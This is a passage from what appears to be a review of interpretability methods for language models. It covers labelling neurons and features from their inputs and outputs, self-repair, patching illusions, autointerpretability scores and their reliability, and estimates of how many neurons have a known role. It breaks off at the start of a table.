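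The effect also depends on whether the prompt gives it a chance to appear. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens direction for "lightning" while it read the question. Claude said "lightning" when it had to name the thought, but the direction had no strong effect on the earlier words of its answer. Someone who looked only at those words would have concluded that the direction did little.

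### The "John" neuron and Anthropic's neuron study

Input and output methods can give the same component quite different labels. For example, the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds that name for inputs as different as hacking tools and scripture, but its automated description leaves the name out.

Reading the neuron's stored output vector through the unembedding could also have been misleading. A neuron in a Llama model multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. One, the gate, controls whether the neuron is on, and the other can be positive or negative. Shone and Dunlap report that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its stored vector. Someone who projected the stored vector onto the vocabulary would see the words that the neuron suppresses at the top of the list and "John" at the bottom.

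The example comes from a study Anthropic published in November 2026. It re-examined three reasons for abandoning neurons as units of analysis: they fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. In it, Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

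On the first objection, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A low figure is plausible because each neuron can push the residual stream only along a fixed line, forwards or backwards, however many different texts make it fire. Much of the apparent mixing of concepts may therefore come from labelling neurons by their inputs. But the figure doesn't measure the share of neurons whose role is known, and a method that interprets vectors as words can reveal little about a neuron whose output no word describes.

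On the second, a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is a little surprising, because the case for the Jacobian lens rests on representations changing with depth. Both could be true if most of the change happens in the early layers, where the logit lens does worst. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. Ablating one of these neurons and seeing no effect is therefore weak evidence against its label.

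In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap tested whether such labels are useful. They chose neurons using the texts that make each one fire, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. Steering models with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with directions from trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

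### Descriptions written from the output side

A language model can label a feature from evidence of how it affects output as easily as from texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tests two ways of gathering this evidence. VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector by the unembedding matrix and gives the labelling model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model under study reads 32 random passages, then lists the tokens whose logits change most on average.

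They tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not, and a description passed if the first group activated it more. For the output test, the target model wrote texts with the feature amplified, and others with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge then picked the set of texts that best matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

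Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, while output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the text-based descriptions passed the input test 86 percent of the time, against 71 percent for VocabProj and 74 percent for TokenChange. The highest score, 90 percent, came from a pipeline that writes several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. The same pipeline produced the description that fails to mention John, so a method can be very good at describing when neurons fire and still miss what one of them does.

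Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. For example, one feature fires on sentences about finance and business competition, and amplifying it leads the model to produce text about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither kind of evidence shows alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had each passed both tests. The text-based and output-based descriptions were similar in 41 percent of pairs. In 23 percent they described different but compatible aspects of the feature, in another 23 percent the output-based description was more general, and in 13 percent the two had no clear connection.

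The output evidence also helped activate features that had never fired on the texts in a public database. Prompts built from the tokens a feature promotes and suppresses activated 62 percent of a sample of such features in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one token. The results show that these features can fire, but such short prompts give little evidence of when they would fire in ordinary use.

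Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. It also somewhat favours TokenChange, since both involve amplifying the feature and examining the words that result. The best methods scored 45 to 50 percent on features in MLP layers, compared with about 66 percent on features in the residual stream. Neither method suits a feature that tracks something like position in the text, which no word in the vocabulary naturally describes.

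### When other components compensate

Researchers who ablate a component assume that the rest of the model carries on as before, but later components read the residual stream and may compensate for the missing one. This is called self-repair, or the "hydra effect", a name McGrath and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied it in GPT-2 small, an early open language model. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a shop, Mary then hands some milk to somebody, and the model should name that person as "John".

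Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of "John" to the output. When a researcher removes the name movers, two other kinds of head change their behaviour. Negative heads normally lower the score of the name that the name movers predict, and they lower it less once the name movers are gone. Backup heads normally pay little attention to a name that the name movers are already copying. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

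With invented numbers for the gap between the logits of "John" and "Mary", the result could look like this:

| Source of the gap | Normal run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +3.0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Backup heads | 0 | +1.2 |
| Everything else | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Total | +3.0 | +1.8 |

The name movers supplied 3 points, but removing them lowers the total by only 1.2, so removal, the stronger method, underestimates their contribution here. Direct logit attribution takes less compute and would have given the full 3, because it measures their contribution on the normal run without disturbing anything.

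McDougall and colleagues attributed the repair to later components by comparing each one's contribution before the removal, $x_c$, with its contribution after, $y_c$. Each component's share of the repair is $(y_c - x_c) / \sum_i (y_i - x_i)$. In the table, the negative heads account for 0.6 of the 1.8 points recovered, or a third. In GPT-2 small, two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the repair on this task.

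### When a patch opens an unused path

Patching can also produce an effect where the model normally has none. This risk arises when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023, and found it in a simple mathematical example and in real models.

Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is +1 for France and −1 for Italy, but no later part of the model reads it. The second strongly affects the answer, but is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The layer is therefore (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Italy, and it plays no part in choosing between Paris and Rome. A researcher now patches from France into Italy along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along $v$ is (1, 1). The patched activation is

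$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so a normally dormant path changes the answer. The model never used the direction to carry the country, though it seems to, because the direction responds to the country and patching it changes the output. Copying the whole layer reveals the mistake, since it gives (1, 0) and the answer stays the same. Researchers should be suspicious when patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole component that contains it.

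The swaps in the Jacobian lens experiments edit two directions, so in principle they carry the same risk. The review cites a check on multi-step arithmetic as reassuring. Gurnee and colleagues derived concept directions another way, from average differences between activations, and these directions had their effects in the same bands of layers. The review still predicts that errors in the lens will matter more when researchers use it to change a model than when they only read from it.

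### How much of one head's effect its label covers

Even a correct label may describe only a small part of what a component does. McDougall and colleagues set out to measure this for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads. On the sentences about John and Mary, the head appears to work against the right answer. Across ordinary text, they found that it has a more general role, which they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

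The head's weights support both halves of the label. For 85 percent of the vocabulary, when the researchers gave the head a token to attend to, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. For 96 percent, when they gave it a predicted token to search for, it attended most to that same token. Both tests used idealised inputs. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78 percent of cases.

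To find how much of the head's effect this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything in the head except copy suppression. At each position they kept only what the head brought from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and replaced the rest with averages. From what remained, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the token it came from. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its average. The share explained is

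$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is the average divergence over a large sample of web text. If removing the head gave an average divergence of 0.0100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.00231, the share would be 76.9 percent, which is the figure they report.

When the two restrictions were applied separately, limiting which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2 percent of the effect, and limiting what it could write preserved 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained part therefore lies in what the head writes. Some of its output goes in directions other than the one that lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

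The averages give more weight to places where the head matters most. In the 1 percent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression accounted for 88.1 percent of the effect, so the share must be below 76.9 percent in some of the others. The test also keeps the head's own attention strengths for the remaining tokens. It shows that most of what the head does is copy suppression, but someone who knew only the label couldn't predict how strongly the head would act on a given text. McDougall and colleagues say they haven't explained what determines that strength.

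The figure leaves out effects that pass through later components. These are the smaller part of this head's effect on the loss, and up to half of that part passes through the other negative head, 11.10. Both heads suppress copying, so when 10.7 stops suppressing a word, 11.10 often suppresses it instead.

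## Testing a written description against the component's behaviour

Researchers can test a component's written description on texts that were not used to write it. Someone who knows only that a feature responds to Arabic script should be able to predict where it will fire in a new text. Researchers usually have a language model, called the judge, make these predictions, and they call the result an autointerpretability score. There are several such scores, and a wrong description can do well on one and badly on another.

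### Predicting the activation at every token

The oldest of the common scores comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. It then used only that description to estimate how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of some test passages, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the estimates $\hat{a}$ and the real activations $a$ over all the tokens:

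$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Doubling every estimate leaves the score unchanged, so the judge has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about a third of one percent) had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 of these neurons.

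The score a wrong description gets in simulation depends on the test passages. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Suppose the feature fires eight times in the test, four times after each word and always at the same strength. Suppose also that the judge predicts a firing wherever the description fits. A test made mostly of strongly activating passages might contain only two other uses of "stop" in 1,000 tokens, while ordinary text might contain 72 others in 100,000.

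| Description | Score on mostly activating passages | Score on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The broad description scores higher on the first test because there are few places where it could wrongly predict a firing. EleutherAI therefore describes simulation as biased towards recall (the share of real firings that a description covers) at the expense of precision (the share of predicted firings that are correct).

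The score also mixes two abilities: knowing which passages activate the neuron and knowing which tokens within them do. Chen separates the two with the identity

$$r = b\,\hat{b}\,r_{\text{between}} + w\,\hat{w}\,r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $b^2$ is the share of variation in the real activations between passages, $w^2 = 1 - b^2$ is the share within them, and hats mark the same quantities for the estimates. The first correlation compares passage averages, and the second compares each token's deviation from its passage's average. OpenAI's test sets mix each neuron's top passages with random ones. On these sets, a predictor given every passage's average activation but no information about individual tokens would score 0.29, well above GPT-4's 0.16. A description that names only the topic of the top passages can therefore score fairly well.

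Even a perfect simulation score shows only that a description predicts when a neuron fires, not what the neuron does to the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. The same description would score equally well in both cases. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited these GPT-4 descriptions in 2023 and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

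### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In one, called detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones fit the description. Detection doesn't test whether the description identifies the tokens on which the feature fires or how strongly it fires, so "legal writing" could pass as the description of a feature that fires only on the "v." in the names of court cases.

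A test can also miss errors because of the passages it uses. Van der Ben and colleagues use the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and ten random ones. A label that fits only the strongest activations can pass this test, so "synergy" might pass for the feature that also fires on "Michael Jordan". The false label "sums ending in 5" would probably pass too, because random text contains hardly any sums that could show it is wrong.

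In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. Half-right labels such as "legal writing" should do worse here, since most words in a legal passage fit them equally well. But a broad description of the right word still passes, because the feature's real firings are on "stop", which fits the description, while the words marked elsewhere don't fit.

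To compute purity, a measure from FADE, researchers start from the concept instead. The judge rates how clearly each passage expresses it, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the researchers drop the unclear cases. They then rank the remaining passages by activation and check whether those that express the concept come first. Suppose the first, second and fourth of five ranked passages express it. The share of passages expressing the concept up to each of those positions is 1, 1 and ¾, and the score is their average, 0.92. The score falls if the feature also fires strongly on something unrelated. A description that is too broad can still score well unless the sample contains many passages that fit it but don't activate the feature.

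*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 such measures penalise a description that leaves out part of what the neuron responds to, and whether they penalise one that adds things it doesn't respond to. Only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall alone failed, as did AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a random positive above a random negative, which van der Ben and colleagues use for detection. Scoring on a mix of top and random passages also failed, so OpenAI's original score is unsound because of how it samples passages, even though its formula passed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that human ratings measure only recall when people see only the strongest examples, so those ratings have the same weakness.

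### Writing new text from the description

Researchers can also have a language model write texts that fit the description, then check whether the component activates on them. This reveals descriptions that are too broad, such as "web development" for the Dart feature. The test does not detect descriptions that are too narrow, since every text written from "stop after don't" would activate the feature in the earlier example.

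*SAEExplainer* uses this test to train the model that writes the descriptions. The researchers add a feature's direction to this explainer's residual stream at a placeholder word, and the explainer describes the feature without reading any example texts. They first train it to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. The explainer then proposes several descriptions for each of a further set of features, and a second model writes texts based on each description. A description's score is the feature's strongest activation in any of its texts. The researchers train the explainer to prefer the best description over one that sounds plausible but scores clearly lower, then repeat the procedure with the improved explainer.

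One test measures whether texts written from a description trigger the feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained explainer's descriptions scored 46 percent on this test, compared with 40 percent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels. The trained explainer led on this test in all six combinations of model and layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test also requires the feature to activate less on unrelated sentences. On that test, the trained explainer was about level with GPT-5 in the same Gemma layer (77.3 against 77.0 percent) and slightly behind in the other layer.

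Training on triggers unsurprisingly improves results on a test of triggers, and the scoring rule has a loophole because it counts only the highest activation. If nine texts leave a feature inactive and a tenth drives it to 80, the proposal scores 80, although the average is 8. An explainer can therefore raise its score by packing a description with specific guesses, since only one has to work. Its description of the Dart feature mentions a library, a file name, a class and two programming concepts. A text written from that description reached an activation of 135.5, when the highest on record for that feature was 80.6. The description clearly identifies something that drives the feature, but a text this extreme is weak evidence of how the feature behaves on ordinary code.

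### A 95 percent score on natural text

Most of these tests use far more activating passages than natural text contains. Suppose a component fires in 1 passage out of 1,000. A judge with the description recognises 95 percent of the passages where it fires (the sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95 percent of the others (the specificity). On a test with equal numbers of both, the judge scores 95 percent. In 100,000 natural passages, the result looks like this:

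| | Judge predicts firing | Judge predicts no firing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fires | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Component doesn't fire | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, or 1.9 percent, are real firings. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $p$, the precision is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

For the component to fire on half the flagged passages, the specificity would have to be about 99.9 percent. A test with ten negatives can't establish that, because a judge with a specificity of 95 percent gets all ten right about 60 percent of the time. Tigges and colleagues' figure of 95 percent for neuron descriptions also comes from comparing firing passages with random text, so it doesn't show how often, in ordinary use, a neuron would fire when its description predicts it will.

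The problem is smaller for common features. In the dictionary that van der Ben and colleagues trained on Apertus-8B, an average feature fires on about 0.24 percent of tokens, so it fires in at most 8 percent of 32-token passages. At that rate, precision would be up to 62 percent. But features differ widely in how often they fire, and many fire less often than the average.

Sampling passages at random doesn't solve the problem if the score is still accuracy. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on only 0.01 percent of tokens, in mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. A random test set may contain neither. The incomplete description "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the judge correctly predicts that the feature never fires. If the judge predicts activation strength in ten equal steps up to the maximum, a single outlier can put all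 the ordinary activations in the lowest step. This happens, for example, when the outlier reaches 100 and the rest lie between 1 and 9.

Their alternative is to give the judge three passages, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's own activation range, and ask it to rank them. A random guess is right one time in six. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct description and one that swapped the middle and high activations. The correct description scored higher for all 80 features on the ranking test and for 67 on the ten-step method. On yes-or-no methods it scored higher for at most 22, because the swap doesn't change where the feature fires. The ranking test is better at checking claims about how strongly a feature fires, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms a description would raise on natural text.

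### Test items that give away the answer

A judge could also score well without using the description. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in the activating passages and 3.6 in the others, because it used a different rule for each group. A judge who was told how many marks the non-activating passages had could score 96.9 percent by answering "no" whenever that number appeared, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 83.8 percent.

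A token's position also helps predict its activation. Neuronpedia centres its passages on the strongest activation, so 91 percent of the activating passages peak at the middle token. Always predicting a peak there, regardless of the description, gives an average correlation of 0.73.

Chen's evidence on whether judges use these clues is mixed. The two models that produced the stored scores did not seem to follow the number of marks, and Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001 when both kinds of passage were given matching marks. But the other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Such passages may be harder to judge, though Llama accepted them almost as often as the others. In a test planned in advance on 49 features, the simulation scores of a third judge, the commercial model Jev, partly tracked the position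 clue, but the test did not show that the clue changes how features rank. Published comparisons may therefore be sound, but the level of a score means little until researchers know what a rule that ignores the description would score on the same items.

Swapping the descriptions between features directly tests whether a model uses them. On passages cut at random positions, Jev scored 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.19 and 0.02. Both models were clearly using the descriptions, even though Llama's 0.19 is much lower than the 0.73 available from position alone on the other passages.

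### Whether a score can be repeated

Van der Ben and colleagues studied whether a feature gets a similar score when researchers repeat the procedure with reasonable changes. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code);
- the random draw of ten passages from a feature's top hundred, repeated five times;
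- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the wording, using the original description and three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the judge, and each comparison covered roughly 100 to 270 features.

Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

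If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance of one feature's score across repeats is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. They call reliability good from 0.75 upwards and poor below 0.5. An ICC around zero means that two scores of the same feature are no more alike than scores of two different features. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
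|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to reliability except in fuzzing, but changing the corpus or the random draw made every score unreliable. Low reliability across corpora could partly reflect real differences in how a feature behaves in code and in prose, but scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. That explanation doesn't apply to random draws. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Researchers therefore can't tell whether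 scores are stable by checking whether the descriptions agree.

Some of this instability may be specific to the set-up. With ten positives and ten negatives, one changed verdict moves a detection score by 0.05, about as much as features typically differed from each other in the draw experiment. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, so there was little signal above chance to reproduce. The researchers describe the simulation score as a prediction for every token, but their published prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation over a few texts would be noisier than one over thousands of tokens. The draws also differed in difficulty. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, which lowers the ICC even if features keep their order. But the order changed too, since the top-ten lists overlapped only about as much as expected by chance.

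The researchers then compared these effects with the effect of switching among three SAE architectures. The random draw accounted for about half of the variance from the five sources in simulation and over 60 percent in purity. The corpus accounted for 60 percent in detection on Pythia and 46 percent on Apertus. Architecture accounted for at most 3 percent, except in detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15 percent. The draw alone accounted for more variance than architecture in every case, though only narrowly in detection on Apertus (17 against 15 percent). A paper that compares two architectures using one corpus and one draw therefore can't safely credit the better score to the architecture.

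Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before anyone interprets such a difference. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, by default the random draw. The ICC should be at least 0.5. The overlap between the top $k$ features of two runs, measured as the number in both lists divided by the number in either, should be at least twice the chance level of about

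$$\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

where $N$ is the number of features. With 250 features and $k = 10$, chance is 0.02, and an average of less than one shared feature is enough to pass. Passing is thus a very low bar for anyone who wants to pick out individual features, and the researchers themselves call it a minimum.

Their reporting checklist covers the corpus, the choice of examples, the number of draws and the explainer, and requires at least one measure of stability. It omits the judge, which they kept fixed in this study, and the choice of negatives, which determines whether a test can detect that a description is too broad.

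The study addresses the reliability of scores but not their validity. Counting the words in a description, for example, would give the same score on every set of test passages but would not measure whether the description is right. Chen also cites work in which dictionaries of random directions score close to trained ones, and repeating the test more times would not reveal that problem.

### Finding out what went wrong

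A description can score low because the feature has no clear pattern, because the explainer missed the pattern, or because the test was poor. Researchers can separate these causes by holding the description fixed and changing the component. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues started from random directions in a layer and adjusted them to match the simulated activations. The average score rose to 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The explainer and judge could therefore produce high scores, and the neurons scored low in large part because they were harder to describe than some other directions in the same layer.

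*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for making this diagnosis on learned features. For each of 16,384 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, the tool shows activating passages, descriptions by three language models and three scores for each description. The user first looks for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then decides whether the descriptions fit the passages. If they don't, the user decides why. The descriptions may have missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a shared context, such as a topic, or the passages may have no coherent pattern. Only this last problem, which the researchers call noisy activation, is a fault of the feature.

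Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool. They classed 45 to 51 percent of the features as well explained and 43 to 46 percent as noisy, and attributed most of the rest to failures by the explainers. On this evidence, better prompts would fix only a small share of the failures. The broad split is more credible than any single percentage, because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand and a classifier labelled the others. Against a reference set of 233 features, the hand-made labels had an F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65, averaged over the categories, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference labels are not independent ground truth either, since one of the researchers decided them with help from a language model.

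The experts were clearly better than the scores at recognising noisy features. A rule that used only the tool's default score thresholds classified 58 percent of these features as well explained and identified 10 percent as noisy, while the experts identified 67 to 87 percent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some "noisy" features may still have a clear role. The experts judged from activating texts, so a feature like the "John" neuron, which makes sense only from its output, could have been labelled noisy.

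Other failures appear only when features are compared. One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that fired on "state". Both had accurate descriptions, but the first seemed to fire on every such word except "state". Researchers who scored each feature separately would not discover that this boundary was arbitrary.

Zhang and Wang argue that a dictionary should work as a set of atomic units, in which each feature stands for one concept and each concept has one feature. The dictionary should also cover all the concepts and contain no unused features, and only a few features should be active at a time. A description score bears only on whether each feature stands for one concept. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, for example, they found one feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose".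 The two rarely fire together, and descriptions of when they fire would make them look like separate units. But they write similar directions into the residual stream, and when the researchers added each direction to the model, both raised the score of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average.

Zhang and Wang also object to weighting all features equally when averaging scores. Across more than 600 SAEs, they sorted features by their average share of a dictionary's total activation. Accuracy on the ranking questions was 61.8 percent for the top quarter and 64.1 percent for the others. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven architectures, but it means that a plain average slightly overstates how well the descriptions fit the features that account for most of the activity.

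## Counting how many components have a known role

Once researchers have labelled some components and tested the labels, they can report what share of components have a known role:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{components that pass the test}}{\text{components counted}}$$

Published results on how many neurons have a known role range from almost none to nearly all. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a small one-layer model on an interpretability rubric, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata, who started the project. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. By the same estimate, about 7 percent of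 poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

These results come from different models and different ways of counting. Anyone making such a count has to decide which components to include, how weak an activation to consider, what counts as a single role, and who judges.

### Which components to count

Leaving out components that are hard to explain raises the share with a known role. In the dictionary of 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 features never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. They excluded all 460 from further analysis. If every remaining feature had a known role, the share would be 100 percent of the features analysed and 89 percent of the dictionary.

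The result also depends on whether researchers count poles or neurons. Suppose 100 neurons have 200 poles, and 180 of the poles (90 percent) have one job each. The other 20 poles could belong to as few as 10 neurons or as many as 20, so between 80 and 90 neurons have two poles with one job each. But if the two jobs are different in every one of these neurons, none of them has only one job.

In recent models, there is good reason to separate a neuron's poles, because they respond to different things even though they write exactly opposite vectors. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that at high activations, each pole of a gated neuron responds to roughly one input direction, and the two directions are nearly at right angles.

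Two poles may still be too few for a gated neuron. Its activation is $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is the gate, $u$ is the other number computed from the residual stream, and $\text{SiLU}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$. This function is slightly negative when $g$ is negative, so the activation can be positive in two ways. With $g = 3$ and $u = 2$ it is about 5.7, and with $g = -1$ and $u = -2$ it is about 0.5. A count by poles merges the four combinations of signs of $g$ and $u$ into two. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in their paper on *GLUScope*, a tool for examining such neurons, point out that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

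The word "neuron" can refer to either an activation inside an MLP block or an entry of the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits used the vector entries when comparing neurons with learned features. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, used the activations instead and got circuits about a hundred times smaller for the same grammar task. They suggest this is because each activation passes through its own non-linear function, which encourages the network to align meaningful quantities with single activations. Nothing comparable encourages it to do so with single entries of the output vector.

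Researchers can also weight components by how often they fire. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the late layers of the 1B Gemma model, these features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary but 57.9 percent of all feature activations. In the 27B model the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 percent. Someone who had labelled only these features in the smaller model could correctly report covering either 6 percent of features or 58 percent of activations.

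### How weak an activation to consider

In the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, an annotator formed a hypothesis about each neuron or feature, then scored how well the hypothesis fit each of several bands drawn from its whole range of activation. The median score for a band was 12 for learned features and 0 for neurons.

Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron has one role if researchers set a high cut-off for which activations to count, but lowering the cut-off gives it several related roles, or one broad role that is harder to name.

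Shabalin and Piotrowski isolated the effect of the cut-off by keeping the model, neurons and test the same. They measured how well a judge could tell apart the texts that activate different units in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Single poles of neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range. The choice of cut-off alone could therefore explain some of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 results.

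A high cut-off is easier to defend if weak activations have little effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works, report that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But the same percentile cut-off can include all of one neuron's firings and only some of another's. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, one neuron fires on 1 and another fires on 100. Each neuron's top 3 percent is 30 tokens, which include the first neuron's only firing and 29 tokens on which it is silent, but only 30 of the second neuron's 100 firings. For this sort of reason, Cammarata is wary of standardising the cut-off and prefers one that suits each neuron's natural range.

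### What qualifies as one job

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs are cases of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from one pattern to a neighbouring one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but could call them one job with an offshoot after learning how the neuron developed.

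The 90 percent figure depends on what researchers count as one job, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one. Allowing two related jobs would raise the share to about 97 percent. Cammarata gives 97 percent for small sets of neurons examined more closely, but that claim is that their strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures, which is an easier standard to meet than having one main job.

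Tigges and colleagues use a different rule. They trace which earlier neurons cause a neuron to fire and which later components use its output, then group the firings with similar circuits into modes. Two firings on unrelated-looking texts can belong to the same mode if the model handles them in the same way. A majority of neurons had only one mode, or one whose causal effect overwhelmed the others. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. It could pass a test that asks for one dominant mode and fail a test that allows only one. (It would not affect Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1 percent unless it added both ideas at the same moment.)

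A causal test can also miss neurons that share a function. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word beginning with a vowel. They switched off the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except for four that matter on many prompts, and then removed neurons from the group of six. The numbers below are the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

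| Neurons removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
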